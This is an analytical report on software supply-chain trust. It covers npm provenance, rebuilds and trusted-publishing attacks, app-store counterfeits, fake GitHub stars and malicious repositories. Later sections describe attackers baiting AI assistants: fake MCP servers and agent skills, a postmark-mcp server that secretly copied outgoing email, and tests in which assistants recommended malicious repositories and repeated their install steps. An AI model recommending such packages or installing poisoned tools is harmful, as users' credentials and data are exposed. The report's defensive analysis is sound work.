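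Most mismatches have innocent causes. One Python package failed to match because its publisher built it with Cython 3.2.3 and the rebuild used 3.2.6. Other workflows generate extra files or edit the source just before publishing. In some of those cases, the provenance records the commit that started the workflow, but the package was built from a later commit.

A mismatch between a rebuilt package and the published one is poor evidence of an attack. Nearly half of the completed rebuilds of npm packages without provenance failed to match, so a registry that rejected every mismatch would block many legitimate releases. A mismatch is stronger evidence when a package's earlier releases have always matched.

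Google's rebuilding service, OSS Rebuild, concentrates on popular packages and sometimes needs human help to work out how to build them. In a comparison on 600 widely used packages, OSS Rebuild verified 26%, Solarin and colleagues' software verified 55%, and 39% could not be verified by either.

Rebuilding also can't help when the malware is already in the source code, because the rebuilt package would contain it too. A perfect match would make the release look safer than it is.

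### Releases built faithfully from malicious source

At the start of June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages containing a worm that steals credentials. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that nobody had touched the protected main branch. npm's trusted publishing identified the workflow by its filename and accepted it on any branch, so the attackers could release from a throwaway one. The provenance correctly named that branch, but nobody checked it. An automatic check could have flagged the branch, whereas TanStack's records contained no such clue.

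On 4 August, the attackers behind the ChainDrop worm took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. Citing Aikido's analysis, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that they added malicious files to the main branch and immediately made a release, which got valid provenance. Within a day, researchers had counted over 430 compromised packages.

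Build isolation wouldn't have prevented this, because the build correctly followed the source code. A rule based on the Source Track that required a second person to review each change might have prevented it, but many packages have only one maintainer and couldn't meet that requirement.

The ChainDrop attackers didn't always get provenance for their malicious releases. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* says the worm typically spread to other maintainers' packages through stolen publishing tokens, and those releases had no provenance. Endor Labs had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and expected to find more. A rule requiring provenance could have stopped much of this later spread, but only for packages that normally publish it.

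GHAPPIER, malware that fetches and runs other malware, appeared in a much smaller package in September. Someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release workflow and published a malicious version that stayed the latest for about 36 minutes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, cites a CloudSEK report, which found that the attacker hadn't exploited any flaw in GitHub or npm. The registry trusted the repository's workflow, so anyone who could change the repository could publish the package.

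The entry for the malicious release is still in Sigstore's log and includes the attacker's commit. This helped investigators reconstruct the attack, but the release would still have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK recommends alerting maintainers whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. The attacker made such a change 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

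Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (28 August 2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher. His census of hijacked packages, which starts in April 2023, contains 4,229 malicious versions, so attackers published most of them some other way. But trusted publishing wasn't generally available on npm for most of that period, and attackers have less reason to target it while they can still use stolen tokens to publish versions of many packages.

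### Whether to publish from a laptop instead

Some experts prefer to keep releases out of automated workflows. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, says in *Publishing securely on npm* that the most secure option for many projects is to publish from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second login factor. It argues that a workflow has more hidden parts and can do more damage if something goes wrong, a view the TanStack attack supports.

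When maintainers publish by hand, a malicious release from a stolen account is harder to detect. In March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of Axios and published two malicious versions. Earlier Axios releases had come through a trusted publisher and these had not, so a check that compared them with earlier releases would have flagged them. If the maintainers had always published by hand, the malicious versions would have passed that check.

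npm's staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it, combines the two approaches. The maintainer needs a second factor to approve the release and, since September, has also had to wait for a malware scan to finish. The person behind GHAPPIER would then have needed the maintainer's npm login as well as access to the repository. This makes an attack harder, though a busy maintainer may approve a release without looking closely, and a worm that has infected the maintainer's computer may be able to get around the extra step.

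### SlugFest and repositories that change hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing that it called SlugFest. A slug is a repository's address on GitHub, made up of the owner's name and the repository's name. GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same if the repository moves or is renamed. The identity token contains both, but npm compared only the slug.

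If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, someone else could claim the old slug and gain the right to publish the package. Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. GitHub already blocks the reuse of some busy repositories' names, but Bloom says it counted only slugs that someone could claim.

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only trusted publishers that maintainers had set up but never used, because npm recorded the permanent number after the first successful release. Most of the exposed packages were small, and together they had just over a million downloads a month. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

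Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish a release.

With SlugFest, a malicious release would have carried a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository at the project's old address. Anyone who compared that address with the one in their notes would have found a match. A reliable comparison has to use the permanent number, because someone else can take over an old address.

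### How many packages publish attestations

Most packages have no attestation at all. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package in their four registries and found attestations on between 2.0% and 6.6%, depending on the registry. (For crates.io, they counted a similar record that the registry keeps of trusted publishing.)

Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates, with signed provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But he included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and just 13.7% of the random candidates he checked in one of his samples met that condition. If none of the others had provenance, the share among all random packages would be about 3.5%, in line with Solarin and colleagues' range. This estimate is rough because the 13.7% covers five registries, not just npm.

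The low figures make the situation look worse than it is for a typical user, because they include the many abandoned packages in registries that will probably never have an attestation. About half of popular, actively maintained npm packages have provenance. But a project with 150 indirect dependencies will almost certainly include many that don't, and whether anyone verifies the records that do exist is a separate problem.

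Missing provenance is also weak evidence that something is wrong. Of 188 packages that had published stable releases with provenance or an attestation, 19 later published one without it. This can happen when a maintainer releases an urgent fix for an old version by hand. Of 1,654 hijacked npm packages, only 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. For the rest, a malicious release without provenance would not have stood out, because earlier releases had none either.

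### A clone with flawless provenance

TanStack, Red Hat, ChainDrop and GHAPPIER all involved takeovers of genuine projects, so the provenance named the right repository. A clone's provenance can be accurate in every statement and still name the wrong one. If someone copies Express's public repository to their own account, changes nothing and publishes the result under a similar name, the build can meet Level 3, the log can contain the entry, and a rebuild can match exactly.

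The same applies to a program that an AI model has rewritten from scratch. A coding agent can set up the public repository and release workflow that the impostor needs, and the certificate is free. Provenance therefore adds almost no work or expense to publishing a clone, and a provenance badge is weak evidence that the publisher is honest.

Provenance helps users who know which repository to expect, because an impostor can't produce a valid record for a repository they don't control. Checking only that a record exists protects users much less. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Seventeen of the releases had weaker evidence than the package's earlier releases, so a tool that looks for such a drop would have flagged them. But the attackers could have avoided 15 of the 17 flags by adding evidence. For 13 of those,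 provenance from any repository they controlled would have been enough.

A tool can take a package's expected source from its past releases and raise an alarm when a new release names a different one. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages with at least two signed releases. Comparing the full identity, including the branch or tag, set off at least one alarm for 125 of them (75.8%). Many projects create a new tag for every release, so the identity changes every time. Ignoring branches and tags reduced the number to 23 packages (13.9%).

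Ignoring branches would also have hidden the throwaway branch in the Red Hat attack. As a compromise, Santos-Grueiro recommends accepting any tag but still comparing branches for projects that use them to maintain older versions. If a tool applied that rule to every package, 48% of the npm packages would still set off an alarm at some point, compared with 14% on PyPI, where more projects release from tags. These counts cover more than two years of releases, so the alarms might be manageable for one package, but a team with hundreds of dependencies would soon start ignoring them.

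History doesn't help someone installing a package for the first time, when a clone is most likely to fool them. The repository link on the package's registry page doesn't help either, because the impostor chose it. The user has to learn the right repository from somewhere else, just as a NetExtender user would have had to know SonicWall's legal name.

Companies are in a better position with their own internal packages, because they know exactly which repositories those should come from. For this reason, SLSA says, Level 2 provenance is effective against dependency confusion.

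## App-store review and counterfeit apps

Most phone users don't know which repository an app came from or which company should have signed it. Apple's App Store and Google Play do some of the checking for them by reviewing apps before listing them. Counterfeit apps, which impersonate someone else's app, have to pass that review to be listed. Many did in 2026, and in some cases the store then sold advertising for them.

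### What Apple and Google check

Developers submit an iPhone app with a description, screenshots and, if the app needs a login, a demonstration account. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the company scans every app for malware and has experts review it. In a statement in 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*, Apple adds that a person has to review every submission, though AI tools increasingly help. Apple also reviews updates. Its software compares apps with each other and flags suspicious changes in updates, according to its annual fraud summary, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

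Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes on Google Play. It uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns, and it keeps checking apps after listing them. Google and Apple both remove listed apps when they find a problem themselves or a user or brand owner reports one.

App-store review partly answers three of a user's four questions about an app. The malware scan and the reviewer's trial run are evidence that the app was harmless on the day of the review. Rules against impersonation help users get the app they meant, if the reviewer notices the resemblance. The listing names the developer, but users still have to know which name to expect. For banking, healthcare and a few other sensitive fields, Apple also says that the company providing the service should submit the app itself. Review doesn't answer the fourth question, whether the app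 matches any public source code, because developers submit the compiled app.

### Rules on copycats and AI-built apps

Under Apple's copycat rule, developers may not copy the latest popular app or pass off a slightly altered version as their own. Developers who impersonate another app or service can be expelled from Apple's developer programme. A third provision, which appears in Daring Fireball's *November Update to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2025), bans using another developer's icon, brand or product name in an app's icon or name without permission.

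The first part is stricter than copyright law, since it lets Apple reject even a rival app with new code and its own name. Apple seems to treat this as a matter of managing its store more than safety. In the EU and Japan, iPhone users can get apps from other marketplaces, and Apple's April 2026 rules applied only the ban on impersonation to those apps.

Neither company bans apps for being written by AI. An Apple spokesperson said that every app must meet the same standards "regardless of how it's built", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). An older Apple rule covers app-generation services, which turn a template into an app for a paying client. Apple rejects their apps unless the client submits them directly. The rule limits who can submit an app, so someone who builds one with a coding model and submits it under their own account complies.

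Apple has tightened its rules twice since the spring. In June it told developers not to submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available", according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). It also said it might remove existing apps in crowded categories, such as flashlights and simple timers, if they aren't updated or don't attract customers. These rules should reduce clutter, but they do little about fraud, since successful counterfeits do attract customers.

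In October Apple gave more prominence to its rule against hidden features. Heer (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, points out that the rule wasn't new, and the April guidelines do contain almost the same sentence. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, finds it telling that Apple strengthened its rules after admitting that such apps already broke them. Clearer wording may help honest developers and gives Apple firmer grounds for closing an account, but it doesn't help a reviewer spot an app that will change its behavior after review.

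### Apple's and Google's figures for 2025

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives exact counts, while Google publishes only a few totals.

| 2025 | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Rejected or blocked | 2,093,244 submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Rejected as copies, spam or misleading | Over 371,000 submissions | Not given |
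| Apps removed after listing | 166,899 | Not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |

Most of the 2 million rejections that Apple presents as action against bad actors had more ordinary causes. About 1.35 million cited Apple's "performance" rules, which cover crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions as well as hidden features. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected. The 371,000 rejections for copying, spam or misleading users are more relevant to counterfeits, but Apple doesn't say how many of them were copies. It also counts submissions, not apps, so a counterfeit app rejected five times adds five to the total.

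The removals are more revealing, because every app that Apple removed had passed review. Apple attributes 90,608 removals to fraud and 72,271 to a clean-up of outdated apps. It lists only 279 under its copycat rule and 1,177 under intellectual property. More counterfeits than that may have reached the store, since Apple can also classify a fake banking app as fraud.

Apple also says it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval to commit financial fraud. None of the smaller categories includes that many apps, so Apple almost certainly counted them under fraud. If so, roughly two-thirds of the apps it removed for fraud had changed after review. A more careful review before listing might have caught few of these, because the fraudulent behaviour wasn't there yet.

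Judging how well review works also requires knowing how many harmful apps the stores missed. A store that blocks 90 fakes and misses 10 has done much better than one that blocks 90 and misses 900, but both can report 90 blocked. An independent audit of a random sample of listed apps could estimate the number missed. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* notes that neither company publishes audited fraud statistics and that they count differently.

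The trends are hard to interpret without knowing how many policy-violating apps Google missed. Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, while the number of accounts it banned fell from 333,000 to 158,000 to 80,000, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* and Google's summary. Google's protections may be discouraging bad actors, as the company says, but the totals would also fall if its new pre-submission checks helped honest developers fix mistakes earlier, or if its reviewers were missing more violations.

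Apple reviewed 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million of them, or 25%, according to Apple (2025). The number of rejections later rose, but their share of submissions fell slightly, to 23%. That might mean better apps or more lenient review.

### Nineteen fake versions of Meta Ads Manager

Businesses use Meta Ads Manager to buy advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. On 30 November 2026, the security researcher Hussein Saleh searched the App Store for "ads manager". The first result was a paid advertisement for AdCampaign Analytics, a two-week-old app with no ratings and an icon like Meta's. Meta's real app came below it. The next day a different fake app had the paid position. Saleh (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, counted 19 such apps released within 12 days.

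Apple had approved the fake apps as other things, including a quotes tool and a shop ledger. After approval, they imitated Meta's app and took over the user's Facebook session. When Saleh logged in to an earlier fake with a test account in 2025, the account's advertising business disappeared within hours.

Saleh had reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025. Apple removed those apps one at a time and closed his report as outside its security team's scope. This time, Saleh says, Apple removed all 19 a day after he published his findings (quoted from 9to5Mac in Tsai, 2026, *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*). The quick removal is to Apple's credit, but it also shows that Apple could act within a day once the problem was public. Nobody outside Apple knows how many people installed the apps, and Heer notes that Saleh may have been the only one.

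The advertisements are the hardest part to excuse. A reviewer who sees a quotes tool has no particular reason to think of Meta, but by the time Apple sold the advertisement, the app, listed under an individual developer's name, had a Meta-like icon and was appearing in searches for a Meta product. Comparing the advertiser's name with the brand's would have raised questions.

This kind of fraud is older than today's coding models. In 2022 Apple removed a fake Facebook advertising app it had approved as a simple document manager, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Scam App That Led to Hijacked Facebook Ad Accounts* (2022). Facebook had flagged the app in mid-July, but Apple removed it only after a journalist asked about it. 9to5Mac listed earlier fake Facebook apps, with names such as "Business ADS Manager". Dozens had passed Apple's review, though far fewer than had reached Google Play.

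### Adware, fake browsers and hidden deepfake tools

McAfee (2026) reported in October that one campaign had put more than 1,900 adware apps, which make money by showing unwanted ads, on over 500,000 devices. According to *Fake Play Store Apps* (Fernandez, 2026), a web agency's summary of McAfee's findings, the apps imitated brands including CapCut, Roblox, PayPal and Netflix, and led users to subscriptions costing up to $49.99 a month. The campaign averaged about 260 devices per app. A campaign like this depends on publishing many apps, so making apps cheaper to produce helps it, even if each one is poor.

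Fernandez also describes two counterfeits that each drew many more downloads. A fake WhatsApp passed 500,000 downloads on Google Play and appeared among sponsored results for some users. A fake Chrome browser passed 100,000 downloads before Google removed it. Its listing had been on the store since August as a game called Ball Bounce, so the listing's age was not useful for judging the app. The developer's name was a better clue, because it was "Hizbartech" instead of Google LLC.

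A smaller case, involving a fake version of the cryptocurrency management app Ledger Live, caused more serious losses. The fake reached Apple's store in April. At least 50 people had funds stolen between 7 and 13 April, and three of them lost seven-figure sums, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls fake Ledger app and Freecash in rough day*. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of harm, and 50 victims would barely change Apple's annual statistics.

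In November, WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites that hid its purpose without impersonating a particular brand. The total includes websites, so the number of apps that passed review was lower. Many of the apps and sites were presented as language tutors or workout coaches, but they gave some users tools for making sexual deepfakes of real people. WIRED's report, as quoted by Tsai, says the operators had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) says Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, which are unrelated to the 19 fake ads managers.

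Apple told WIRED that the nudify apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers changed them afterwards. That may well be accurate, and it implies that approval gives users little assurance about what an app does later. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that an earlier set of about 38 such apps across both stores had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, so they were not obscure.

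The public accounts give no evidence that AI models wrote the code in any of these cases. The deepfake apps used AI to make images, but that doesn't show how their developers wrote them. The accounts do describe reuse, which was possible before coding models existed. Saleh thought the fake ads managers came from one template, and McAfee found that the apps in its adware campaign shared a code base. A model may still have helped with the code, icons or listings, but it would be a guess to say these cases happened because AI made software easier to write.

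### From matching code to matching icons

Researchers began searching for copied Android apps when copying usually meant reusing the original files. In *Detecting Repackaged Smartphone Applications in Third-Party Android Marketplaces*, Wu Zhou, Yajin Zhou and colleagues (2012) looked for apps that someone had unpacked, altered and republished. They reduced each app's instructions to a fuzzy hash, which covers the code piece by piece so that most of it still matches after a small edit. They then searched six unofficial stores for apps that closely matched one in Google's official store but carried a different developer's signature, and concluded that 5% to 13% of the apps on those stores were repackaged.

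In *A Multi-modal Neural Embeddings Approach for Detecting Mobile Counterfeit Apps*, Rajasegaran, Karunanayake and colleagues (2019) looked for counterfeits by comparing what users see, namely each app's icon and description. They used neural networks to turn these into lists of numbers, so that similar icons or texts got similar numbers, and searched about 1.2 million Google Play apps for lookalikes of the 10,000 most popular ones. They found 49,608 apps that strongly resembled a popular app. Of these, 2,040 contained malware and 1,565, possibly including some of the same apps, asked for at least five more sensitive permissions than the original.

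Only about 4% of the lookalike apps contained malware, so a store that rejected every lookalike would turn away many ordinary competitors. Some of the rest may still have been counterfeits that collected advertising money. Searching for lookalikes is most useful for choosing which apps a person should examine first.

The ProgramBench results suggest that an AI rewrite can defeat code matching. An impostor has less freedom to change the icon and name, because a counterfeit has to look like the original to fool anyone. Searches for similar icons and text should therefore work better than code matching, as long as the store repeats them after approval and before it sells an advertisement for the app.

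A search for lookalike apps needs an original to compare with. The video-editing company Kapwing has no iPhone app, yet customers wrote to it about subscriptions they had bought in one that used its name, according to Kapwing's *Apple's Inadequate Response to App Store Trademark Fraud*. A search of existing App Store apps would have found no genuine Kapwing app to match. Apple would have had to check trademark registers or its own list of developers, since Kapwing says it has a developer account.

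Both stores now use AI in review, though neither has published how accurately it finds copies. Apple's *Guideline 4.3(a)*, a page explaining spam rejections, lists shared source code, repackaged templates and similar apps across several accounts as warning signs. The fake ads managers appear to have fitted that description, but 19 of them still passed review. Honest developers also complain that their apps are flagged by mistake. One small studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as spam or copies because of common gameplay mechanics or their visual style. Legitimate games can share a template, so Apple can't reject every app that matches another.

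### More submissions, longer waits for some

Reviewers have had to handle far more apps since AI coding tools spread. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps on the App Store in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (New York Times, cited in Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the half-year figure was double that of a year earlier, while downloads rose only 2%. Most of the additional apps evidently found few users.

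Submissions, which include updates, have grown too. They averaged about 175,000 a week in 2025, based on Apple's annual total. This spring Apple said it was handling more than 200,000 a week, and in October it reported an average of 378,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks. Apple attributes the surge to AI development tools, but it hasn't said how many of the apps were written with them, and no figure separates counterfeits from ordinary new apps.

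Apple gave the same average review time, 1.5 days, on both occasions. At an illustrative ten minutes each, 378,000 submissions a week would take 63,000 hours to review, or 1,575 people working full time. To keep the same average while submissions nearly doubled, Apple must have added reviewers, spent less human time on each app or automated more of the work. It told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded automation and given priority to updates for existing apps.

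Several game developers, however, reported waiting weeks for approval of new apps. One had five apps that Google had approved within 24 hours but that had been waiting over a week for Apple. These developers were anonymous and may have come forward because their cases were unusual. Their accounts can still be consistent with a low average review time, because hundreds of thousands of quick updates can keep the average low while new apps wait much longer. Another studio saw no delay in updates to an established game. Google Play's review times had stayed about the same.

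*The App Store review process needs fixing* (Friedman, 2026) argues that reviewing routine updates to established apps takes time away from catching fakes. Moving reviewers to new apps and unfamiliar developers makes sense, but moving too many would leave a gap for anyone who changes an approved app or takes over a trusted developer's account, as the ChainDrop attackers did with packages. Apple's 59,000 removals for changes after approval suggest that this gap is already large.

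### Whether review protects users or lends credibility to fakes

The argument for central review is that it blocks many bad apps before anyone can install them and lets one company withdraw an app from sale everywhere at once. Google found more than 27 million new malicious Android apps from outside its store in 2025. Identity checks and account closures also make repeated attempts somewhat harder. The argument against central review is that users are less careful inside a store. Saleh thinks people trust what they download because of review, so a counterfeit that Apple has approved may fool someone who would never install an app from an unknown website.

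Both effects can be real, and a simple calculation shows how they trade off. Suppose review stops a share c of counterfeits, and each one that gets through deceives k times as many people as it would have without the store's approval. If fraudsters attempt the same number either way, review reduces the number of victims as long as

(1 − c) × k < 1.

If review catches 90% of counterfeits, users are worse off only if the store's approval makes the remaining ones more than ten times as effective. If review catches half, the threshold falls to twice as effective. Neither company publishes its catch rate, and nobody has measured how much approval increases a counterfeit's effectiveness, so we don't know whether review leaves users better off overall. A large increase is more plausible for a fake cryptocurrency wallet, which people might not trust at all outside a store, than for a free game.

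App-store review probably still does more good than harm against common malware. It is a much weaker guide to who made an app, but stores could improve this without inspecting any code. They could refuse to advertise an app in searches for a brand name unless the developer has some connection to the brand, and show the developer's name more prominently.

Faster removal would help too. Kapwing says that impostors publish apps under its name six to nine times a year, and that Apple typically forwards its complaint and asks the two developers to resolve it. One developer took three months to withdraw a fake, then published another within five months. When Kapwing reported apps to Google, Google replied the same day that it had removed them. Kapwing is an interested party, and its experience may not be typical. Apple's slower procedure gives an accused developer a chance to respond, which matters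 when a large company uses a trademark complaint against a smaller rival. When a complaint includes a registered trademark and evidence that customers have paid for the wrong app, Apple could suspend the listing while it hears the developer's side.

Apple closed more than 192,000 developer accounts for fraud in 2025 and restored only 499 on appeal. It may have been right in nearly all of these cases, but the closures have been less of a deterrent than one would expect from the total, because a fraudster who can open another account loses little when Apple closes one. The fake ads managers seem to have come from separate developer accounts, so closing one account would have left the others in place.

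## Copied repositories and manufactured reputation

App stores review submissions, but GitHub lets anyone publish a project without review. Programmers therefore judge an unfamiliar project by its stars, downloads, history, documentation and search ranking, and by whether anyone recommends it. Several of these signs were easy to fake before coding models existed. AI most affects the signs that used to take effort or judgement, such as good documentation and recommendations.

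### What it costs to fake each sign

GitHub users give a project a star to bookmark it or show appreciation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers charging between $0.10 and about $2 per star in July 2024. The cheapest offered 100 stars for $10, so AI could not make fake stars much cheaper.

A script can inflate download counts by fetching the same file repeatedly. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes attackers who inflated downloads and ratings so that their malicious add-ons for AI agents appeared above legitimate ones.

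An impostor can get a long commit history by copying a public repository, because the history is copied with the code. Recent activity used to require someone to keep making changes, but it can now be automated. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, published a developer's account of finding a malicious copy of their hackathon entry. The copy had more than 2,000 commits, and the ones the developer could inspect only rewrote the readme repeatedly. The developer blames an AI agent stuck in a loop, though a simple script could have done the same.

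Those empty commits also moved the copy above the original in search results, which rank recently updated projects higher. The original's author had not updated it since the competition.

A good readme now takes almost no effort to produce, as Willison showed with a repository made in half an hour. The fake hackathon entry's readme was poor, full of emojis and vague claims, but other impostors have produced much better ones.

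Recommendations were probably the hardest sign of a trustworthy project to fake, because an impostor had to convince a person who might try the software before recommending it, but AI assistants now recommend projects they have never run.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Hao He and colleagues built StarScout, a tool that looks for two patterns in GitHub activity. They ran it on the public record from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

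The first pattern is low activity, in which an account gives a single star, does at most one other thing in the same repository that day, and does nothing else on GitHub. Real people sometimes do this too, so StarScout ignores the pattern in repositories with fewer than 50 such stars.

The second is lockstep, in which the same accounts keep starring the same projects at about the same time. A group of accounts U and a group of repositories R match this pattern if

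- U contains at least n accounts and R at least m repositories, and
- each repository in R got stars from at least ρn of those accounts within some period of length Δt.

The researchers set n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days. A match therefore needs at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days. Thousands of strangers may star one popular project in the same month, but the same few dozen people are much less likely to do so for ten projects.

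The two patterns flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories were probably innocent, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars. Each repository also had to have at least one month with more than 50 suspected fakes, making up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

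Nobody can tell from a single star whether it was bought, so He and colleagues checked their results indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the 847 repositories in a known malware operation and 76% of the accounts that had starred them. To look for false alarms, the researchers checked how many repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

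This is strong evidence that most of the flagged repositories were involved in some kind of abuse, but weaker evidence that they had bought stars, because GitHub may have deleted them for malware. The researchers note that even a tool that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 180 repositories.

The trade in fake stars grew sharply in 2024. That July, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had fake-star campaigns. Of the repositories with such campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. The names of the deleted ones suggest malware posing as pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots. Many of those that remained looked more like ordinary AI or blockchain projects whose owners wanted attention.

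Fake stars seem to be a poor way to build a reputation. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars, and after two months the association turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and a project that buys stars may fail for other reasons. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's Trending page, and only 229 had packages in a registry. About 70% of those packages had no dependents in the registry.

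The final version of the paper came out in April 2026, but its data end in December 2024, so it can't show whether coding agents have since made fake accounts more convincing.

### An OpenClaw installer with a real contributor

OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent. In March 2026 the security company Netskope reported a GitHub repository that offered an easy way to install it. The repository had a detailed readme, working installation commands, and stars and forks from throwaway accounts, but its prominent download buttons led to malware.

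The commit history was probably the most misleading sign, because anyone who checked the contributors would have found a genuine person with a good record. Before the project became public, its owner had invited a developer with a 568-star repository of their own to help. That developer wrote working code, possibly in good faith. The owner alone then added the malicious files, under a commit message about updating the readme.

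Netskope's software detected the package from its behavior when it ran. Scanners that examined its files one at a time missed it because neither of the two main files did anything harmful on its own. The malicious files had been available for almost four weeks when Netskope reported them on 20 March.

Netskope linked the repository using OpenClaw's name to more than 300 malicious packages. The other packages offered game cheats, a phone tracker, cryptocurrency bots and much else, and Netskope confirmed only three repositories. It suspects that AI helped to produce the packages, partly because folders were named after extinct birds and kidney diseases. That is possible, but a script that picked words from a dictionary would also produce such names.

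### FakeGit and the assistants that recommended it

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a larger operation called FakeGit. Island, which makes a web browser for companies, found about 7,600 malicious repositories under 6,600 GitHub profiles. More than 800 posed as agent skills (folders of instructions and scripts) or as MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which are programs that connect an AI assistant to a service such as email.

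FakeGit imitated both projects and people. One repository copied the name of ComposioHQ's awesome-claude-skills, a collection with over 67,000 stars. The copy had 63, which looks respectable to someone who hasn't seen the original. Another repository belonged to a profile that copied an established developer's, with a username that differed by one character. Public catalogues of AI tools then listed FakeGit repositories more than 600 times, and some reproduced the fake repositories' readmes, including the download links.

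Island also tested whether AI assistants would recommend the copies. When asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. That repository had only five stars, so the assistants evidently gave little weight to popularity. In response to a different request, Claude Code recommended a harmless skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it noticed the problem and refused. Island published only a few examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

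The AI-themed part of FakeGit peaked in April 2026, when its operators created nearly 300 repositories. Island published its findings on 20 July, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that two other research groups, Straiker AI and Derp.ca, had found the same malware in fake MCP servers before then that year. Island does not say how long individual repositories stayed online. It counted 14 million downloads from about 200 of them, though some may have been automated.

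### postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025, someone copied its official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied the publisher on every email an AI assistant sent through the server. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm, so users had no official package there to compare with the copy.

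The package's name misled people, and so did its publisher's record. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour, says the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. He also had 31 other packages on npm, so a background check would have made this one look safer.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the harmless versions lasted about two days. These dates don't support Koi's account of a slow betrayal, with 15 good versions and a tool that could be legitimate "for months" before turning harmful. A long list of version numbers can look like a long record even if someone published them all within a few days.

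The package had gone from npm by 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its publisher deleted it after 1,643 downloads in total. This didn't remove it from the computers of people who had already installed it. Koi's estimate that 300 organisations were using it was a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week. If each of 19 versions attracted the 60 to 100 automated downloads that Eriksen reports for a new npm package, automated downloads would total 1,140 to 1,900, so the package may have had very few real users.

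### Marketplaces for agent skills

Skills are an easy target because the market is new. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites one marketplace that grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. The researchers studied 6,309 listings from two marketplaces and found that the median publisher had only one listing, so most publishers have hardly any record to judge.

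Choosing the wrong skill can have serious consequences because a skill works with whatever access the agent already has. Half of the listings showed signs that they could run commands on the user's computer, and 13% showed signs that they could reach passwords or other credentials. Most of the skills with these capabilities are probably honest.

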